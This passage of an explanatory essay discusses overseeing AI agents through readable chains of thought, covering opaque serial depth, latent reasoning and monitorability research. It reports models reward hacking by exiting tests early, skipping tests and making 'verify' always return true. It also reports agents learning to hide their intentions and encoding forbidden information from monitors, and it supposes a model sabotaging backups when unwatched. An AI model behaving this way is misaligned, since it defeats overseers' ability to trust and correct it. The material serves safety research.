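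reply = review(reply)      # a person or program can edit or block it
```

The overseer can then intervene at several moments:

| Moment | What the history contains | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first turn | Instructions, list of tools, request | Edit the goal, for example by adding "do not change any tests", or remove a tool |
| After the first reply | A plan and a call to look up versions | Strike out part of the plan, or veto the call |
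| After the second reply | The choice of 2.3.1, the stated reason and a call to install it | Change 2.3.1 to 3.0.0, or ask for a comparison |
| After the test results | One failed test of an invoice date | Swap in a different model to judge the failure |
| After the third reply | A question for the user, or an edit to the test | Answer the question, or veto the edit |

Swapping models is easy because the history is text, which any language model can continue. The new model might detect a mistake that the old one would justify. But another company's model can't use any part of the history that is encrypted, such as the blocks in Codex that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

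An oracle would answer the same request with a complete list of commands. The user could reject the whole list before anything happened, whereas the loop gives that protection only if it pauses before every tool call. But the oracle has to write its list without seeing any test results. If the list includes "update the invoice test", the user has to work out whether the test is out of date or the command would hide a fault. In the loop, the same edit appears next to the output of the failed test.

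An oracle's reasoning may be harder to inspect if it returns only the finished plan, but an oracle can also write out its steps, and the Explainer in Scientist AI would produce statements for people to check. A loop has less of an advantage over oracles like these.

### Why weaker models might be enough

Paul Christiano, whose research centre started the evaluation team that became METR, made the best-known case for language model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on these agents instead of larger language models.

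One of Christiano's reasons is that a good loop lets a weak model do more. If a scaffold lets today's model do useful safety research, for example, nobody has to train a larger one for that work. Christiano was particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal. He thought this was tied to the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end, so using weaker components should make it less likely.

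Christiano also thought each step would be more sensible. Given a goal, a program like AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly, because the model predicts what people would do. Developers don't have to turn the goal into a number that the agent could game. He thought such agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted) appeared.

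Despite this, he was ambivalent about deliberately making agents better. He tentatively guessed that the effect would be good, partly because neglecting agents could create an "overhang". If companies spend billions on larger models and almost nothing on loops, someone can later get a sudden jump in ability at little cost by improving the loops. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

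### How much planning fits into one pass

Fabien Roger tried to make the weakness of a single step more precise. Most language models are transformers, in which each forward pass goes through a fixed stack of layers and each layer works on the output of the one below. A pass can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of steps that depend on earlier steps is limited by the number of layers. In 2023 Roger proposed three claims that he called the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses:

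- The first AIs able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
- A single forward pass can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
- These models will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

He gave the hypotheses a probability of around 20% if such AI arrives before 2030.

Roger expected models to have fewer than 2,000 layers by then. A neuron in the brain takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to devise a complex deceptive plan, enough time for more than 100,000 steps in a row. A model can get that many steps by writing. If it writes 4,000 tokens and one in ten records something useful, it gets 400 times as many steps as in one pass. With 100 layers, this would raise the limit from 100 steps to 40,000, but an overseer could read the 4,000 tokens.

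The comparison with neurons is rough, since a layer does far more than a single neuron firing. A network may also have learned the result of a long calculation in advance. Cotton-Barratt compared this to how people know that 3 × 7 is 21 without working it out. He expected a single pass to fail to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, but he thought a model might still have very clever ideas stored.

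In reply to this kind of worry, Roger argued that training would not favor storing a plan for taking over the world, because carrying out the first 1% of such a plan earns no reward. He was less sure about skills, because an AI that is extremely good at hacking might do enormous damage by following simple habits, without much planning.

Even if Roger is right, an overseer has to catch the dangerous text, and he estimated how reliable it would need to be. Suppose a system writes one deceptive plan an hour and the overseer misses one in a million. Over ten years the system writes about 87,600 plans, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 8%. If developers learn enough from each plan they catch to make the wait for the next one 1% longer, the system writes only about 680 plans and the chance falls below 0.1%. This assumes that the corrections make the model less deceptive. If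 they only teach it to hide its plans better, the overseer will miss a larger share of them.

### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) focus on goals in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model together with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The surrounding program controls how the model uses each file. They say none of their arguments depend on these agents having real beliefs or desires.

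Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing list of memories. A language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and plans the resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for votes. Anyone could read his file to find out why he did this.

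Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that written goals help with three problems in AI safety. One is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. The developers of a language agent can instead give it the written goal "try to win the race".

Another problem is that an agent may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In one experiment, agents trained where keys were scarce and chests were common learned to collect keys for their own sake. People can tell a language agent that keys are only for opening chests. The remaining problem is that people can't read a neural network, and a language agent helps with this by keeping files they can read.

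The paper illustrates the effect on risk with estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each row below assumes that the rows above it are true and that someone has built artificial general intelligence, or AGI:

| Claim | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder than building AGI that might | 40% | 4% | 20% |
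| Some AGI systems meet situations that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The risk falls by a factor of about 200 in one version and about 5 in the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find it difficult to give precise probabilities, and the reductions are judgements they put into the calculation. The table shows what those judgements imply, but it isn't evidence for them.

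A written goal also helps only if the model pursues it as written. "Try to win the race" solves the boat problem if the model understands the sentence and has no competing habits. If developers then train the model on its game score, it may go back to circling the lagoon for points, even though its written goal is still to win the race.

When an AI's goals are easy to write, criminals can easily write them too. The philosopher Yum argued that aligning AI in this way could therefore make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's central claim concerned catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. The argument for loops therefore covers accidents but not misuse, as does the argument for oracles.

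Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also grant that it may be safer not to build agents at all. But they have doubts about oracles, because goals might emerge unexpectedly as developers improve them. They recommend that any money spent on making AI more capable go to language agents instead of reinforcement learning agents or ever larger models.

### Whether the text means what it appears to mean

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed externalised reasoning oversight, a research plan centred on trustworthy text. A model would write out its reasoning, and people would supervise that reasoning as well as the answer. This required tests for whether the written reasoning was authentic, ways to build models that pass the tests, and tools to scan the reasoning for deception or attempts to gain power. If a tool found either, it would block the action and raise an alarm.

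Roger summarised authentic reasoning as complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the output. The causal part is the easiest to test. In the earlier example, a model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68. A tester can change 68 to 58 and let the model finish. If it answers 398, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, it got the answer some way other than through the written steps.

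A 2023 follow-up, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and did not use it at all for others. Replacing the reasoning with a row of full stops gave no gain in accuracy over answering directly, so the benefit of written reasoning didn't come just from having more forward passes.

More recent work is less encouraging. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried to make models reason honestly by penalising unfaithful reasoning. The models complied on the surface, but their answers were often causally independent of their written reasoning. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Bengio, Fornasiere and others argue that current chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

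These results matter more for some of an overseer's edits than for others. If the overseer changes 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 in a tool call, ordinary code installs 3.0.0 regardless of the model's reasoning. But if the overseer deletes the sentence about preferring smaller changes, the model may still choose the smaller change. The overseer therefore has much firmer control over the model's actions than over its reasons. A goal in a file is closer to a reason, so editing it gives less control than editing an action.

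Roger replies that overseers don't need complete or causally accurate reasoning for every task. A model can multiply 17 by 24 without writing out the steps, then make up the working afterwards, without endangering anyone. Overseers do need the model to be unable to perform an extremely hard task, such as planning a takeover, without writing out at least some of the relevant steps. Made-up explanations may then cause false alarms, but they won't let the model make a long plan without writing any of it down. This defends the argument against unfaithfulness of the kind in the arithmetic example, provided that the model needs the text and doesn't write the important steps in a hidden code.

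John Wentworth raised a different objection to Lanham's proposal, one that applies even if the AI's stated reasoning is entirely honest. He pointed out that people usually drive a species to extinction by changing its environment for some other reason. An AI might likewise carry out a huge industrial project without ever thinking about the people it harms. Its reasoning would contain nothing suspicious, so the overseer would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan. The agent that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class is a small example of this problem.

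Lanham answered that her proposal addressed a different danger, that of a model reasoning in ways people would disapprove of. Someone in the discussion suggested using several other models to look for side effects. Wentworth thought asking an AI which side effects to look for was much the same as asking it what people should do, so the overseers would already need an AI they could trust. The loop still helps a little, because an overseer can stop the project partway when harm starts to appear.

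### A model that recognises the loop

A capable model might also use the loop to pursue its own goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent built on a future model, GPT-10. Someone asks the agent to organise a Valentine's Day party, and GPT-10 writes a party plan that secretly serves its own goals.

They think the architecture makes it very difficult for the model to manipulate the agent. Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to answer misleadingly. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it can continue a plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people can read them. In an online discussion, they said the model would have to work out that a prompt came from an agent, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and store the plan so that only it could find it again.

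Their critic in the discussion thought the first part was easy. A prompt might list three failed ideas that are the same ones the model would have tried first, and the model could then infer that a program was calling it repeatedly. Current agents don't have to infer this, because the history starts with a list of tools.

The critic also argued that the model might not need to store a secret plan, because it could work out the same plan again if it left the situation roughly as it was. Suppose a model would sabotage a backup whenever it sees that nobody is checking the logs. Each new call could reach that decision independently, and the memory file would contain only ordinary notes about backups. This is a serious gap in the argument from visible memory, although the plan would have to be short enough for the model to work out in a single call without writing it down.

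One defence is to give each model call less context. The research group Ought was working on systems that divide reasoning into steps that don't share the wider context. A model asked only "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" has little to manipulate. This defence is harder to apply to a model that chooses software for live servers, because it needs to know a good deal about them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose two other defences. Developers could keep an older model such as GPT-4 and improve the agent's memory, speed and tools instead of its model. Or they could use a newer model for planning and have GPT-4 grade each plan for danger, blocking the agent and investigating its model whenever a plan fails the check. The second defence assumes that GPT-4 can detect a bad plan from a more capable model. A reader of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini noted that Christiano had worried about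 attacks on the base model in a somewhat similar earlier scheme, and that his solutions had significant drawbacks. The reader had seen no similar discussion about language agents.

### What Christiano and Habryka predicted

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, predicted in a reply to Christiano's post that developers would not build agents this way for long. He expected them to train models end to end on complicated, game-like environments to teach long-term planning. He also thought that training on human ratings already pushed models to plan internally, because it strongly pressured them to give short answers. He considered this among the worst ways AI could develop and thought the result would not be easy to audit.

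Habryka accepted that prompts could help a model think. He doubted that splitting a task between separate calls and combining the results helped, and he pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work. He also thought the way OpenAI's code-writing models produced whole solutions at once was not at all humanlike.

Christiano answered that models do much better when they can write one sentence after another, as a person would, and that they seemed to have learned this almost entirely by copying human reasoning. He also clarified that he was defending better scaffolds and a better understanding of agents, and that neither did much to help people optimise agents end to end. Between them they made several predictions:

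| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Will written reasoning keep its advantage? | Yes. The gap between immediate answers and answers that use reasoning, tools or decomposition will keep growing. | No. Models will learn to do the same thing internally, and this will take over. |
| Will written reasoning stay faithful? | Less and less for questions of any fixed difficulty, because models will learn to answer them in one go. | Less and less as models become more capable. |
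| How much will end-to-end training improve performance? | At most marginally, and probably less than training on human ratings did. | Probably a lot. |
| How will models work after training on task results? | They will still use steps that look understandable, break tasks into understandable pieces and use human interfaces for tools. | They will use tools much as people do, but their code for sub-problems will become less readable. |
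| Will it help to split tasks between calls that don't see the whole context? | There is a 50% chance that it obviously helps about as much as chain of thought. | He knew of no natural task where it beat good prompting. |

Habryka made the prediction about code tentatively and said he wouldn't bet on it yet. He was right that developers would train agents on long tasks, but most of the table concerns how that training affects the text.

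The two agreed more than the exchange suggests, since both expected a model's written reasoning about easy questions to become less informative over time. The crux is whether there will always be harder questions that a model needs to reason through in writing. If there are, an overseer can ignore what the model writes about easy problems such as arithmetic and monitor its long plans. If models eventually make long plans internally too, the overseer will be able to monitor only their actions.

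### The bitter lesson

Habryka's forecast fits a pattern that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the bitter lesson. Over 70 years, AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but then general methods that used more computing power overtook those systems. A scaffold with separate steps for planning, checking and remembering seems to build in human knowledge in the same way.

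Cotton-Barratt took this seriously. He expected that if developers optimised a whole agent for performance alone, its scaffold might stop making sense to people and its parts might stop communicating in ordinary language. But he gave several reasons for thinking that readable agents could survive:

- Developers can use more computing power to search among readable scaffolds. If language models propose the candidates, this may even be faster than searching through every possible design.
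- If early agents are readable, later ones may inherit the design, much as living things have kept DNA whether or not it is the best possible molecule.
- Developers can require readability and accept some loss of performance.
- If machines develop a more efficient language, people can maintain tools to translate it.

He suggested a chain of auditors for systems whose thoughts no person could follow. A slightly weaker AI would check the strongest one, a still weaker AI would check the first auditor, and so on down to something people understand. Every auditor would have to be trustworthy, since one bad one could mislead everyone below it.

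A participant in the discussion of Lanham's proposal used the term "legibility penalty" for the performance an AI loses when it has to explain its decisions, since many decisions are easier to make than to explain. Another replied that some valuable work, such as programming and mathematical proof, is easy to put into text. An AI that controls a fusion reactor might perform much worse if it had to justify each adjustment in English, but an agent that updates a software package would not.

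The penalty might also be avoidable. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes models that can end a forward pass before it has gone through all the layers, and claims that this could improve safety while using less computing power overall. Stopping early leaves less room for unwritten reasoning and saves computing power, but the saving would have to exceed the computing power needed to write more tokens. Developers could make models stop early more often for dangerous work and less often when they mainly want performance.

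Christiano's plan gives another reason to doubt the argument. He thought it unlikely that developers could stay competitive by relying on chain of thought and decomposition alone. In his plan, they would use these methods to get better answers, then train the model to produce those answers directly. He would have based the reward for each action on an overseer's judgement of it rather than on its consequences, and he thought this was about as safe as imitating people. But after each round of training, the model can do in one step what previously took a page of text, so an overseer would have less to read unless the agent moved on to harder tasks.

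## What keeps reasoning in text, and what pushes it out

The crux between Christiano and Habryka is whether hard problems will keep requiring models to reason in text. That depends partly on the design of the transformer, which limits how many steps a model can take in a row before it has to write something. Developers can remove that limit by changing the design. Even where the limit holds, training can make the text less useful to a monitor.

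### Why a transformer has to write

Each layer of a transformer can use what the layer below computed at the current and earlier positions in the text. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. The model can only get a result from the top layer to the bottom by writing it as a token.

Suppose a model has L = 100 layers. If it has to answer immediately, its longest chain of dependent steps is about 100. A longer prompt gives it more positions to process in parallel but doesn't lengthen that chain. If the model first writes T = 10,000 tokens, each token can depend on the one before, so the chain can reach about L × T = 1,000,000 steps. A monitor then sees a new token after every 100 steps.

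This limit applies only to steps that must happen one after another. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 boxes, each containing the number of another box, and asks where someone ends up after following the numbers 1,024 times. A person would open the boxes one by one. A network could work out where two moves lead from all the boxes in parallel, combine those results to get four moves, then eight, and finish in ten rounds. A task that looks long may therefore fit into a single pass. A model may also have memorised a plan during training, and then it needs only enough steps to recall it.

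Some kinds of planning probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which actions have uncertain effects. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve such planning problems in general. Brown-Cohen et al. infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

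They also replace the number of layers with a more exact measure, because researchers can disagree about what counts as a layer. They break the network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each. Adding eight numbers then takes three rounds, since pairs can be added at the same time, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through these operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read, such as a written token.

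The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of answers could replace any amount of reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, so they calculate upper limits on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

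The calculation depends on judging what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also suggest asking what training rewarded, because a network that learned to predict human writing will probably use words in their ordinary senses. But they note that a transformer could in theory hide undetectable messages in its text, and they expect that developers could eventually train one to do so.

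### How much models do without writing

An upper limit on hidden reasoning doesn't show how much of it a model does, but researchers can test this by making the model answer immediately. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, did so with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition maths problems. The model solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3 ..." before the answer. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect.

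Models released before 2024, such as those in the 2023 follow-up to Lanham's proposal, couldn't use filler this way. Newer models seem to use the extra positions to do more work in parallel. Filler doesn't give them a longer chain of dependent steps, because nothing the top layer computes gets back to the bottom layer. The extra work is a small example of useful computation that leaves no trace in the text for a monitor to read.

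Redwood Research ran a similar test with factual questions that require two or three steps. To name the country where the inventor of dynamite was born, for instance, a model has to recall the inventor and then his birthplace. With filler that counted from 1 to 300, the results changed as follows:

| Model | Steps | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
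| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. The tester had to write the start of the model's reply and count any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. This could have lowered the scores, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised them a lot.

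Both models get much worse when a question needs a third fact, so they still seem poor at long chains of reasoning without writing. But the range of tasks they can do this way is growing. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites work which found that recent models also have longer time horizons when they can't use a chain of thought.

Each increase in how much reasoning a model can do in one pass lets it make some further decisions without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer can't rely on the text to explain them. Choosing between datelib 2.3.1 and 3.0.0 takes a step or two, so a current model could probably do it in one pass and write "the smaller change" as its reason afterwards. Planning to take over the company's servers would take many more steps, unless the model had memorised a plan or found a shortcut.

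### How deep current models are

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for which tokens count as readable. A token counts only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output at that point through pre-training on text, code, images or similar material. It doesn't count if anyone has added other kinds of output, such as vectors or an invented vocabulary, or has trained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal activity.

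For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the number of values in the vector the model keeps for each token, S is the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a model with 100 layers, d = 16,384 and room for about a million tokens (S = 2²⁰). Each layer contributes 56 + 20 + 17 = 93 operations, so the total is 9,300. Doubling d raises this to only 9,700, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. Companies can therefore make ordinary transformers much larger without adding much room for hidden reasoning in a row.

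The open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined follow this pattern. Their depth has grown slowly over recent years, and none that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are exceptions to the link with layer count. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer because it carries information through the text differently, which the researchers find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to a flaw in their measure, since the extra steps involve very little computation.

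Companies keep the designs of most leading models secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth could still have changed a lot recently. If the models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

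Sheffield and colleagues want companies to report the depth because anyone with the design and training plan can calculate it before training starts. But the depth measures only how much hidden reasoning the design allows, so it would stay the same if training turned the chain of thought into gibberish, or if developers followed Christiano's plan and trained a model to skip its written steps.

### Reasoning in vectors

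A written token carries very little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Developers therefore have a reason to let a model pass vectors from one step to the next instead of text.

Coconut, a method from Meta, lets a model reason without writing text. Instead of choosing a token at the end of a forward pass, the model feeds the vector from its top layer back into the bottom layer as the next "thought". With 100 layers and 10,000 such thoughts, the chain is a million steps long, the same as with 10,000 written tokens, but all of it is opaque.

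Reasoning in vectors, which researchers call latent reasoning, also changes how training works. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so training can't calculate how a slightly different token would have helped the next forward pass. With a vector, training can calculate the effect of small changes and adjust each number to make later passes more accurate. Sheffield and colleagues worry that this would shape the vectors in ways that don't correspond to anything people understand.

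Other designs also add depth. The table uses the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where D is the size of the vectors and T the number of tokens or thoughts:

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Opaque depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, updated at every token | (L + T) × log D |
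| Latent chain of thought | Vectors | L × T × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | Stored vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A looped transformer is harder to classify. It runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Running 60 layers twice makes it about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers, and its makers could easily run them ten times. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth through loops would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

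Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows that vectors can sometimes be readable. It starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises all of them together up to 48 times. For a longer answer, it finishes one canvas and starts another. Each revision uses the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the tokens to which the model assigns high probability there.

If people can't read those vectors, DiffusionGemma's longest opaque path has up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times as many as in Gemma 4, the ordinary model it is based on. If people can read them, the path has 23,571 operations, 1.1 times as many as in Gemma 4. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which reduces the figure by about two thirds.

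To find out which figure was closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens that the model gave a probability above 3% and treated the rest as equally likely. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, maths and science. On 800 user prompts, most of the kept tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up at that position or close to it. Even in the first revisions, fewer than 15% fitted neither description.

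DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4 in a set of standard tests. This may be partly because its answers ran over many canvases, and its reasoning passes from one canvas to the next through finished text, as in an ordinary model.

Some of the model's reasoning does disappear, though. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it. The finished text doesn't contain the 3, so a monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see this happen.

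They don't expect these findings to hold for every latent design. DiffusionGemma is built so that its vectors are blends of ordinary tokens, and they think heavy training on outcomes might make such vectors much harder to read. They also see an obstacle to abandoning text entirely, because models learn to reason in human language during pre-training and may need a great deal more training to find something better.

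### Training on results

Outcome-based training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a good result. Because models are first trained on human writing, useful reasoning is likely to be in plain language, but outcome-based training doesn't require it to stay that way. A shorthand that people can't read earns the same reward if it leads to the same result.

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* how much the chain of thought revealed to a monitor during this kind of training. They studied OpenAI's most advanced model at the time as it learned to program. The model had to add features to software so that all the automatic tests passed, and it could read files, edit them and run commands.

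The model found two ways to cheat that worked in almost every task. One exploited a bug to exit the program early, before all the tests had run. The other raised a special error that made the testing software skip tests. Training rewarded these tricks, and they spread until the team fixed the underlying faults.

The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with a simple prompt to look for cheating. Baker and colleagues ran it in two versions. One saw only the agent's commands and final output, and the other also saw its chain of thought. To score them, the team searched for the two tricks with simple text patterns:

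| Measure | Actions only | Actions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that matched either trick | 81% | 77% |

At these rates, if the agent cheated 1,000 times, the first monitor would miss 400 cases and the second would miss 50. The second would also raise about 280 alarms that matched neither trick, compared with about 140 for the first. Not all of these would be false alarms, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating and the text patterns covered only two kinds.

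The monitor that could read the chain of thought also caught tricks that worked only on particular tasks. The agent wrote empty functions where the tests were weak, copied expected answers out of test files, and recovered a reference solution left behind in compiled form. In one case, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it could "fudge" the result, then made a function called "verify" always return true. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, and the early exits at about the same time as they did.

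This is good evidence for the readable loop, since a weaker model supervised a stronger one and access to the reasoning cut its misses by a factor of eight. The evidence is strongest for the two common tricks, which Baker and colleagues could count. For rarer tricks, they could say only that their researchers hadn't found many that the monitor missed. In a separate experiment, they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and the agent eventually learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

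Later tests by OpenAI suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on results has so far made no meaningful difference to monitorability on average at the scale of its leading models. On some tasks that needed less reasoning, however, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. This fits the transformer's limit, since a model has to write out its reasoning only when a task needs more steps than fit into one pass.

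OpenAI also found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A company can often choose between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer and does about equally well. The smaller one is easier to monitor but uses more computing power for each answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

### Training for shorter reasoning

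Companies have an incentive to avoid that tax because every token takes time and money. They can train models to reach the same answers with less text, and many researchers expected such training to remove the steps a monitor needs.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2,223 competition maths problems using three methods. One cut off answers at a fixed length, another put a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. With three target lengths, this gave 15 combinations of model and method.

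To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without seeing its chain of thought. If the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 72%, they gain 12 of a possible 40 points, and the score is 30%. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it stayed about the same or rose, even though some of those models wrote far less. One model's reasoning became 65% shorter, while its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

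Most of the losses came from changes in the answers. Before training, one model that predicted diabetes from patient records answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts when glucose was in the diabetic range, about half when it was borderline and a quarter when it was normal. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose much less closely. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A perfect account of the model's usual reasoning wouldn't have helped much, because the model no longer gave consistent answers.

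Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models hints about a user's opinions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. No trained model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some wrote 70% less. Shorter reasoning can still reveal a hint's influence because a model needs only one sentence to say that a user's politics affected its answer.

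They also added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. With a target of 512 tokens, the scores of all three models fell by more than 0.2, and one went from 0.87 to 0.62. Some chains of thought stopped mentioning the remark, while others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model claimed to have reached on medical grounds. The drop depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length.

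Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover complex agent tasks, the case that matters most for outer loops. A maths or medical question has one answer to explain, but an agent that works for hours makes many decisions. Pressure for brevity could make it leave out the explanations that seem least useful for finishing the job, which might include its reason for editing a test.

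### Rewarding steps instead of results

If training on results causes much of the trouble, developers could instead train on judgements of each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it rewards each action without counting later rewards. An overseer provides the long-term view by judging how useful the action is likely to be.

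Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ..., the rewards from this step and all later ones. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises r₁ + a₁, where a₁ is the overseer's approval. The overseer may take as long as needed and consult other people or models, but must not look at what the action caused.

In one experiment, a model had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It got a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct tests earn 1 point, and that code earns 1 on easy tests but only 0.6 on thorough ones:

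| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary total | Overseer's approval | MONA's reward for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they help the model later. MONA removes that benefit, and the overseer's approval favours thorough tests. In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that made the code trivial. It scored well on its own tests but badly on better tests the researchers had kept aside. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but did much better on the researchers' tests.

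Another experiment more closely tests whether notes in a loop can be trusted. A model summarised a loan application, then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The applicant's nationality helped predict the outcome, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary as a code and use it in the decision. MONA prevented this because it didn't reward the model for writing summaries that made the later decision more accurate.

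In a simple grid game, an agent could earn extra points by blocking the camera that kept score. Ordinary training taught the agent this trick, and MONA again prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this protection can fail if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes, because information from later steps then affects the reward for earlier ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule that an oracle's reward should cover one answer at a time addresses the same danger.

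MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the overseer or exaggerating the benefits of an action. A model trained with MONA is also not an oracle, because the overseer's approval rewards actions for their predicted effects, and the rules for Scientist AI forbid such rewards. But the effects the model learns to pursue are ones that an overseer foresaw and liked.

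The drawback of MONA is that it can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer judging the move at the time would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because they think the risks it addresses are still limited. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't assess.

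Process-based training also has to leave the private reasoning alone. Baker and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for how its chain of thought looks is a form of process-based training. They suggest developers could reward some of the written steps and leave the rest unrewarded for monitoring.

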